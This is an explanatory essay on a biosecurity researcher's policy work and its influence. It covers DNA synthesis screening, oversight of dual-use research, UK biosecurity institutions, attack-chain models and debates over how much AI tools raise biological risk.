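Many scientists buy DNA made to order. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and check that the customer is legitimate. In 2006, journalists from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London home. It was too short to be dangerous, but Nelson thought the supplier should have noticed. When she gave the interview, no country legally required screening. Many companies had agreed to do it voluntarily, but the quality varied and there were some gaps in what they checked.

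A computer can compare the sequences, but false alarms take up staff time. A trained person has to interpret the match, ask the customer about it, and decide whether to inform the authorities, and Nelson said it was not always clear how to do that. Customers expect their DNA within a day, and prices are so low that even one full-time specialist is a significant cost. She also worried that strict rules in Western countries would push orders to India and China. Wiblin proposed banning imports from companies that don't screen. Nelson agreed that governments would eventually need such controls, but thought they would have been easier to introduce ten years earlier, when the industry was small.

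The database is also a hazard, because someone could steal it and because adding a sequence to it reveals that the sequence is dangerous. Nelson had no solution to this. She wanted more research into screening methods and accepted that no system would stop everyone.

The costs have fallen since then. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, credit free, open-source software for much of the fall. Nelson's former colleague Piers Millett has worked on one such tool and told a UK parliamentary committee about its launch. Franz and colleagues also cite a British analysis which found that screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. This is probably the one that CLTR, Nelson's later employer, published in December 2025. Any such ratio depends on how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody has good data on either.

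The United States has partly addressed the problem of orders moving abroad. On 5 November 2026 it announced that government-funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers that screen. The requirement will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to a Chinese news report by 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Because the rule applies to the buyer, these researchers cannot avoid it by ordering from another country, and foreign companies must screen if they want them as customers. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty.

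The policy does not cover privately funded buyers or machines that laboratories already own. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to correct the first omission. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told reporters that there are ways to make a dangerous pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA, and that screening is only one of many measures governments need.

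### Reviewing dual-use research

Ethics committees protect the people and animals in an experiment, but Nelson pointed out that they seldom consider the general public, who could catch an engineered virus if it escaped and who never consented to the risk. She wanted people with biosecurity expertise to review dual-use research when scientists apply for a grant, while they run the experiments, and before they publish. When Wiblin worried that experts would still be asking for more research on the problem in ten years, Nelson replied that the gap was in oversight.

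Refusing a grant does the least damage because nobody has done the work, but reviewers have to guess the results. During the experiments, a committee can stop a project that becomes dangerous. By the time a journal editor sees the paper, several people already have the knowledge, so the editor can only limit how far it spreads. Editors told Nelson they were unsure whether this was their job. More oversight would also add to scientists' paperwork, and few people have the expertise to act as reviewers.

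She conceded that it can be very hard to tell whether a project does more good than harm. Suppose an experiment has a one in 100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, so the research would have to save more than 100 lives on average to be worthwhile. If reviewers know the chance only to within a factor of ten either way, the threshold could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 lives. They could still reject projects that promise almost no benefit, but their review wouldn't settle disputes over research that might prevent a pandemic.

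Scientists can also get round a refusal by trying another journal, as the horsepox researchers did. Nelson and Lewis suggest "no-undercut" rules for funders and journals. They don't define the term, but presumably one journal would agree not to publish what another had rejected as too dangerous. Suppose each journal has a 90% chance of recognising a dangerous paper. An author who tries up to ten journals has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of getting it published. Under a no-undercut rule the first rejection is final, and the chance falls to 10%. But if the first journal wrongly judged a useful paper dangerous, no other journal would publish it. Authors could also post their work online without a journal, so the rule would work better for grants than for papers.

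### Fifteen experts and four recommendations

In July 2019, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy opened an inquiry into how the government was preparing for infectious diseases and biological weapons. On 23 August in Oxford, Nelson gathered fifteen experts from fields including medicine, law, bioethics and synthetic biology. In four hours they listed 46 ideas, discussed eight in detail and agreed on four.

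- A liaison in the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, would connect biologists with the police and intelligence agencies. The FBI already had an agent in a similar role.
- A Home Office minister would be responsible for dual-use research and technology, and could oversee an independent regulator.
- A Biosecurity Leadership Council would bring officials together with outside experts, map the risks and advise on policy.
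- A National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety would produce guidance for laboratories, including amateur ones, and encourage them to report accidents. Its model was a national centre that had changed how British scientists use animals in research.

The submission also criticised the government's first Biological Security Strategy, from 2018. That strategy had promised a central point of contact for dual-use research, but a year later Nelson and her co-authors found that nobody had the job. They also noted that Britain had no rules or guidelines on DNA screening. In the strategy, the government reported spending £16 million to help other countries meet international health rules, which they pointed out was only 0.12% of the annual aid budget.

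The workshop is weak evidence that these were the best four ideas. The group had four hours for 46 ideas, or about five minutes each. Ten of the fifteen contributors had an Oxford affiliation, and four of those belonged to FHI, so a different group might well have chosen other ideas. The submission gives no costs for the four recommendations and does not list the ideas the group dropped. Its factual claims are stronger, because anyone could check whether a minister or a set of guidelines existed.

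Nelson knew that a new body might achieve nothing. In the interview she compared some councils to a cog that has come off its gear and turns without moving anything. The 2018 strategy had already run into a similar problem. Lord Browne, a member of the Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (2021), said the strategy made the Security Minister responsible and set up a governance board, but the board had met only twice in two years. The ministerial committee above it disappeared in July 2019, when the government needed the capacity for Brexit. Britain already had a responsible minister on paper, so appointing another would not have been enough without staff, regular meetings and someone outside government to check progress.

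### The proposal for a national institute

In 2020 Nelson and Lewis made a more ambitious proposal, for a National Institute for Biological Security. It would operate just outside government and cover natural, accidental and deliberate threats, whereas the new Joint Biosecurity Centre had been set up in response to COVID-19. Its priorities would be to counter biological weapons, develop defences such as tests that can detect any pathogen, promote responsible biotechnology worldwide, and train specialists.

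Nelson and Lewis wanted Britain to treat biological weapons as a security challenge comparable to nuclear weapons. They also argued that state weapons programmes get too little attention compared with terrorists, and will account for a growing share of the risk. States do have far more money and skilled staff than any terrorist group, but Nelson and Lewis offer no figures on how much attention either threat receives.

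To show what is at stake, they describe a hypothetical pathogen that combines the worst features of three well-known diseases and could spread unnoticed before killing hundreds of millions of people. They give no evidence that anyone could make it. Each feature comes from how a particular virus behaves in the body, and a designer might not be able to combine them. The example shows why early detection matters, but not how likely such an attack is.

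The proposal is only three pages long and does not set out a budget, staffing plan or legal powers. It argues for one body to look at every kind of biological threat, but a minister could not have used it to choose between a new institute and a stronger team in an existing department.

### What the government adopted

A general election cut short the 2019 inquiry before its planned hearings. The next Joint Committee resumed it with COVID-19 as the test case and received 31 written submissions, some updated from the earlier inquiry. It published *Biosecurity and national security* (2020) that December. The committee found "a striking absence of leadership" on biological security and called for a National Centre for Biosecurity and a task force in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government policy. The centre has almost the same name as the one in Nelson's submission, but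 it is unconfirmed whether the committee took the idea from her group.

Nelson told the Lords committee in February 2021 that, as far as she knew, there was still no minister overseeing dual-use research. In June 2023 the government replaced the 2018 strategy with a new one, which led to several of the changes below.

| Proposal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Home Office minister for dual-use research, possibly with a regulator | A lead minister for biosecurity as a whole, with a Cabinet Office unit; no dual-use regulator |
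| Biosecurity Leadership Council | Set up in 2023 and later renamed the Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel |
| Liaison between bioscience and security | No such post in the government's 2026 progress report |
| National Centre for Biosecurity and Biosafety | No close equivalent |
| National Institute for Biological Security | Not created |
| Rules on DNA screening | Voluntary guidance since October 2024; a law under consideration |

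The council is the closest match. A ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary records, calls it the UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, almost exactly the name Nelson's group had proposed. Ministers published the DNA screening guidance on the council's recommendation, according to the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025). But the council deals mainly with the responsible use of engineering biology, a narrower focus than the group wanted, and a minister chairs it alone instead of sharing the role with an outsider.

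The government is also spending £1.83 billion on a Network of National Biosecurity Centres, which are large laboratory sites for studying human and animal diseases and defending against biological weapons. They do not do the job of Nelson's proposed centre, which was to change how other laboratories behave. The UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) reports that UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder, has updated its statement on dual-use research, meaning work that others could misuse. The statement applies to the people and organisations it funds, so it leaves out much private research.

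The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) covers buyers and sellers of synthetic DNA as well as the machines that make it. In 2025 Blair and Hague called for a law requiring British laboratories and companies to buy only from suppliers that screen. In February 2026 a minister replied only that the department was monitoring how many organisations followed the guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Genetics*, 2026). In its July report, the government promised to decide within a year whether to make the guidance compulsory.

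In August ministers were considering changing existing laws to require screening, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already disbanded the department that wrote the guidance. In October the government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, a research programme that does not require anyone to screen orders. More than six years after Nelson's interview, Britain was still deciding whether to make screening mandatory, while the United States had a binding rule for some buyers.

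Delivery has been uneven in other areas too. Blair and Hague found that the 2023 strategy had started more slowly than expected, and they still wanted a national biosecurity adviser and a task force in the Cabinet Office. In its 2026 report, the government assessed its own work and claimed progress on all 15 of the strategy's goals.

It is much harder to show that Nelson's work caused any of these changes. Her advice reached Parliament, where Lord Browne referred to her evidence when he questioned her in 2021. The council's name is the best sign that her advice also reached the officials who wrote the 2023 strategy. But her group had modelled its council on the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, so officials could have arrived at a similar name independently. The government had promised a contact for dual-use research before the Oxford workshop took place, and an international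 group of DNA companies was already promoting screening. COVID-19 then gave ministers a far stronger reason to act than any submission could. Nelson's later employer, CLTR, has a seat on the advisory panel and presented its cost-benefit analysis of screening there in January 2026. CLTR can therefore influence policy directly now, but this is not evidence that her work at FHI shaped the 2023 strategy.

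## From engineered pathogens to AI and biology

Nelson's publications at FHI mention AI only occasionally, usually as an aid to defence. In the February 2020 interview, she suggested using machine learning to design vaccines. SARS still had no vaccine after 17 years, and she said most candidates had failed the first stage of human trials, which tests only for safety. She told Wiblin and Harris that computer models could give developers a much better idea of which candidates were safe and effective before testing them on animals or people. Human trials would still be necessary, but developers could start them with stronger candidates.

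Nelson and Lewis gave another defensive use in a footnote to their proposal for a national institute. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, had a programme called FELIX (Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators) to detect signs of genetic engineering. Investigators could use such a method to tell an engineered pathogen from a natural one. FELIX grew out of discussions about machine learning at In-Q-Tel, a technology investor that works for the same agencies. Nelson and Lewis cited it as an example of how their institute might look for ways to use new technology in biological defence.

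### Protein design in the 2020 horizon scan

One publication from this period, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), does treat AI as a possible source of danger. It was an attempt to identify developments in biology that would soon matter to society. Nelson and Piers Millett were among its 36 authors.

The 38 participants produced a list of 83 issues and gave each a score from 0 to 1,000 for likelihood, impact and novelty. Because some people score more generously than others, the organisers subtracted each participant's average from their scores and divided the results by the spread of that participant's scores. The 41 highest-scoring issues went to a workshop in Cambridge in October 2019, where 25 of the participants discussed each one for about ten minutes and voted again in secret. Of the 20 issues chosen after this discussion, 11 had ranked outside the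 top 20 in the first vote.

One of the 20 was the design of proteins for chosen functions, which the group expected to matter within five years. Machine learning was getting better at predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and Kemp and colleagues thought this could remove long-standing obstacles to new medicines and industrial chemicals. They warned that the risk of deliberate misuse would grow with the field, and that someone might design agents more lethal than existing ones. Another of the 20 was the "cloud lab", a company that runs experiments for customers over the internet and may not ask what they are for.

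The forecast about protein design was good, since by 2023 researchers had released several AI tools that design new proteins. None of the 20 issues concerned language models, the technology behind chatbots. Nelson's contribution to the warning cannot be determined because the scoring was anonymous. An earlier scan, published in 2017 before she came to Oxford, had already listed automated tools for biological design.

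### Counting the steps to an attack

Of Nelson's FHI papers, the one AI researchers have used most directly is *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020), which does not appear to be about AI. Sandberg and Nelson asked whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many people with few resources or from the few actors with a lot, such as states. They described an attack as a chain of N steps, from forming the intention to releasing the pathogen, and assumed that an attacker must complete them all.

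If an attacker has a chance p of completing each step, the chance of completing all N steps is pᴺ. Sandberg and Nelson assumed that p rises with an actor's power along an S-shaped curve, and that the number of actors falls steeply as power increases. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10,000 weak actors with a 10% chance at each step and ten powerful ones with a 90% chance. If all of them tried a six-step attack, the weak actors would on average succeed 10,000 × 0.1⁶ = 0.01 times and the powerful ones 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.3 times. With only three steps, the averages would be 10 and 7.3. A successful attack that requires many steps is therefore more likely to come from a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as technology removes steps.

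Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits attackers most. Suppose an attack takes six steps, five with a 50% chance of success each and the sixth with a chance of one in 10,000. Making the five easier steps certain to succeed would multiply the overall chance by 32, while raising the hard step's chance to 50% would multiply it by 5,000. Governments would then gain most by keeping at least one step very hard.

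The model gives the likely source of an attack if one happens, but not the chance of one, and nobody has measured its inputs. It is also hard to reconcile with Nelson and Lewis's prediction, made the same year, that states would account for a growing share of the risk. If biotechnology mainly shortens the chain, weaker actors' share should grow instead. The prediction makes more sense if new technology mostly gives states weapons they could not have built before.

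### The argument after ChatGPT

Nelson's 2019 article claimed that making a pathogen required less and less tacit knowledge, that more people were becoming able to do it, and that information itself could be hazardous. Language models added a new mechanism for all three. A scientific paper is written for readers who know the field, but a chatbot can explain the same material to a beginner, answer follow-up questions and help find out why an experiment failed.

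Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the risks of language models from those of AI trained on biological data. He expected language models mainly to give more people access to existing knowledge. He introduced the term "biological design tools" for systems that help design proteins or other biological agents, and expected these mainly to increase the harm that skilled people could do. For instance, the tools might help them overcome the evolutionary trade-off between a pathogen's deadliness and its transmission. The two effects call for different policies, because limiting what a chatbot tells beginners does little to stop an expert from misusing a design tool. Sandbrink described many of these risks as speculative.

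Sandbrink was also more precise than Nelson about tacit knowledge. Some of it is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, and he thought AI assistants might not help much with this until laboratory robots could do the work. Some consists of small adjustments that scientists could describe but rarely write down. The rest comes from combining several kinds of expertise, as a team does. He thought AI assistants could help with these last two kinds. If he is right, AI could remove one tacit-knowledge barrier but not another, so it would be a mistake to look for a general decline in tacit knowledge.

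By then, Nelson was working on the same problem as head of biosecurity policy at CLTR. In October 2023, she and Sophie Rose published *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*. They examined where AI might help in the steps from malicious intention to deliberate release. They also sorted biological design tools by what they can do, how mature those abilities are, and which uses carry a high risk of misuse. In their announcement, *Report launch*, they warned that people could overstate the threat as easily as overlook it.

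Sandbrink's argument resembles Nelson's FHI work, but that does not show that he took it from her. On tacit knowledge, he cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea decades earlier, and a 2014 article on biological weapons. He cites Rose and Nelson's report only for the range of other biological AI tools. He apparently added that citation in a revision, since he first posted his article four months before their report came out.

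Other writers relied on her more clearly. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, cited both Sandbrink and the CLTR report when it advised a US government agency that AI could lower barriers for non-experts and increase the maximum possible harm. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* thanks Nelson and Lewis among more than 30 people, which is much weaker evidence because it shows that the author consulted them but not what they contributed.

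### Applying the chain to AI

Researchers who disagree about the danger have used Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 chain. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin and colleagues (2024) cite its description of the stages of an attack, although they doubt that current tools add much to the risk. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Walsh (2024) divided an attack into six steps and gave each a rough rating: forming the intention, making a plan and obtaining genetic data were already fairly easy, creating the pathogen and testing it were hard, and releasing it was somewhere in between. If so, AI that helps only with the early steps would change little, which fits Sandberg and Nelson's result about the hardest step.

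Walsh also showed why laboratory results can exaggerate what AI adds. In one project, machine learning produced antibodies nearly 29 times better than those from a conventional method. But the team had spent more than a year developing its AI system, and a conventional team could have used that year for further rounds of improvement. The AI method that did best in this task did worst in a very similar one. Estimating the effect on risk would require knowing how much time and money the AI saved overall, and Walsh found too little published data to determine that.

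Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, were more worried. ESM3 is a model for designing proteins, and anyone can download its smallest version. They judged that it could plausibly make four of seven steps easier, and cited Sandberg and Nelson to argue that AI can raise the risk without solving every step. If a model doubled an attacker's chances at each of four steps, the overall chance would rise 16-fold, but it would still be tiny if one of the other three steps were almost impossible for that attacker. Their judgment about the four steps was also subjective and not based on any experiment.

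Qureshi and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with linking the abilities of biological design tools to steps in the chain. That paper's abstract doesn't mention such tools, while Nelson and Rose describe making this link in their 2023 report. Qureshi and colleagues draw on Nelson's work either way, but only the 2023 report shows her applying the chain to AI.

### How much AI helps

Everyone in this debate agrees that AI can provide information, but they disagree about whether a novice can turn it into laboratory work. Harvard's Belfer Center argues that language models can substitute for tacit knowledge that people used to acquire over decades. By contrast, the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* argues that written instructions are unlikely to be enough, and that a designer still has to test the result repeatedly in the real world. It leaves open whether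 more interactive teaching would change this.

Hong and colleagues tested this directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. This is the best evidence against the idea that a chatbot quickly turns a beginner into a capable biologist, because the trial measured practical laboratory work, while most other evidence comes from written tests.

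The trial was too small to exclude a moderate benefit. If it divided the participants evenly and 10% of those without AI completed the tasks, AI would have had to raise that rate to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller improvement could still matter if thousands of people tried. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that beginners lack.

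AI systems have since become better at acting on their own. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) studied agents, which are language models that can carry out a series of actions with other software. They found that agents could begin to operate biological design tools, and that this could reduce the expertise a user needs. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, looks at the same combination. Sandbrink had expected agents and design tools to be combined. The combination weakens his distinction, because an agent that can run a design tool for a beginner would both widen access and raise the ceiling of harm. But operating the software is only an early part of the work, and Lee and colleagues called for separate tests of whether agents can design anything useful.

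Richard Moulange, who has written with Nelson at CLTR, thinks AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biology, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview they recorded in January 2026. In the same interview, published by 80,000 Hours, he worried that AI could help even a state such as Russia build something worse than anything yet seen. A trial with novices cannot settle this concern, because it is about the most harm AI could enable.

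*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, from July 2025, reports estimates by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. If those rates stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher one.

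These estimates are opinions about an event with almost no precedent, so nobody can check whether the experts are well calibrated. The experts also made them before Hong and colleagues published their trial, which suggests that good answers may not translate into good laboratory work by beginners. The virology condition concerns only a test. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, they would justify considerable spending on prevention, because an increase of just 1.2 percentage points a year would mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average.

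### Controlling tools and data

Nelson's later proposals for biological design tools were more modest than those she had made for risky experiments. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a CLTR paper on which she was the last of four authors, Smith, Rose and colleagues argued that people did not yet understand the risks well enough to write suitable regulations. They wanted the government to review the tools regularly, fund research on safeguards and draw up voluntary guidelines for developers. One possible safeguard was to build tools that refuse to produce harmful sequences. They preferred reviews of the scientific literature to direct tests of the tools, which they considered impractical at the time.

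CLTR later helped carry out part of this plan by creating a Global Risk Index of biological design tools with RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the index as a forerunner of its own project. Whether Nelson worked on the index is unconfirmed.

In August 2026 RAND went further and proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protecting biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). This extends Nelson's point about hazardous information, which concerned sequences and methods that a person could read and use. A large dataset on dangerous pathogens might be of little use to a human reader but still teach an AI model which changes to a pathogen matter. Restricting access to such data could limit what new models learn.

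The measure would come too late for data that is already public. It would also affect medicine, because researchers use the same tools and datasets to develop treatments. Controls would therefore work best on new data with a clear link to dangerous traits, and someone would have to decide which data qualifies. Nelson faced a similar problem with the database for DNA screening.

Existing AI law covers these tools poorly. Qureshi and colleagues found that ESM3 falls largely outside the European Union's AI Act. Training even its smallest version took about ten times the computing power that the European Commission's guidelines treat as a sign of a general-purpose model, but the guidelines also include the ability to generate language as a criterion, and ESM3 generates proteins. Qureshi and colleagues credit Nelson and Rose with warning in 2023 that narrow definitions would leave such loopholes.

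### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an organisation that resembles Nelson and Lewis's proposed institute in some respects. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab's purpose as using advanced AI to strengthen the country's defences against biological threats.

| | Proposed National Institute for Biological Security (2020) | AI Biosecurity Lab (2026) |
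|---|---|---|
| Main role | Strategy, coordination and advice | Research and development with AI |
| First priorities | Four, from countering biological weapons to training specialists | Earlier detection; faster vaccines and treatments |
| Funding | No figure | £100 million from government; up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Place in government | "Adjacent to the government" in one passage, "within government" in another | Independent non-profit organisation that works with government agencies |

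The Lab overlaps most with Nelson and Lewis's institute in developing defences. Nelson and Lewis saw that the available responses to a new disease were either quick or highly effective, never both, and the Lab's first tasks address the same gap. But they had expected a separate research agency, then being planned, to help develop the technology while their institute worked out what was worth building. The Lab is closer to that agency than to the institute. Its announcement gives it no role in countering state weapons programmes or promoting responsible research abroad, and no authority over laboratories or AI companies.

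The headline figure of £300 million should also be treated with caution because it includes non-cash support from AI companies. OpenAI is offering £100 million in computing power and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of this pays for laboratory staff or equipment, and the companies set the price of their own credits. The arrangement gives the Lab tools it might not otherwise get, but makes it dependent on companies whose products could add to the risk it works on. The government hopes philanthropic donors will also contribute.

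The Cabinet Office does not mention FHI, CLTR or Nelson in its announcement. Moulange has been on secondment to the government since his interview, which gives CLTR's ideas a possible route into policy. However, no public evidence connects him or Nelson to the Lab, and many other people had also proposed earlier detection and faster vaccines.
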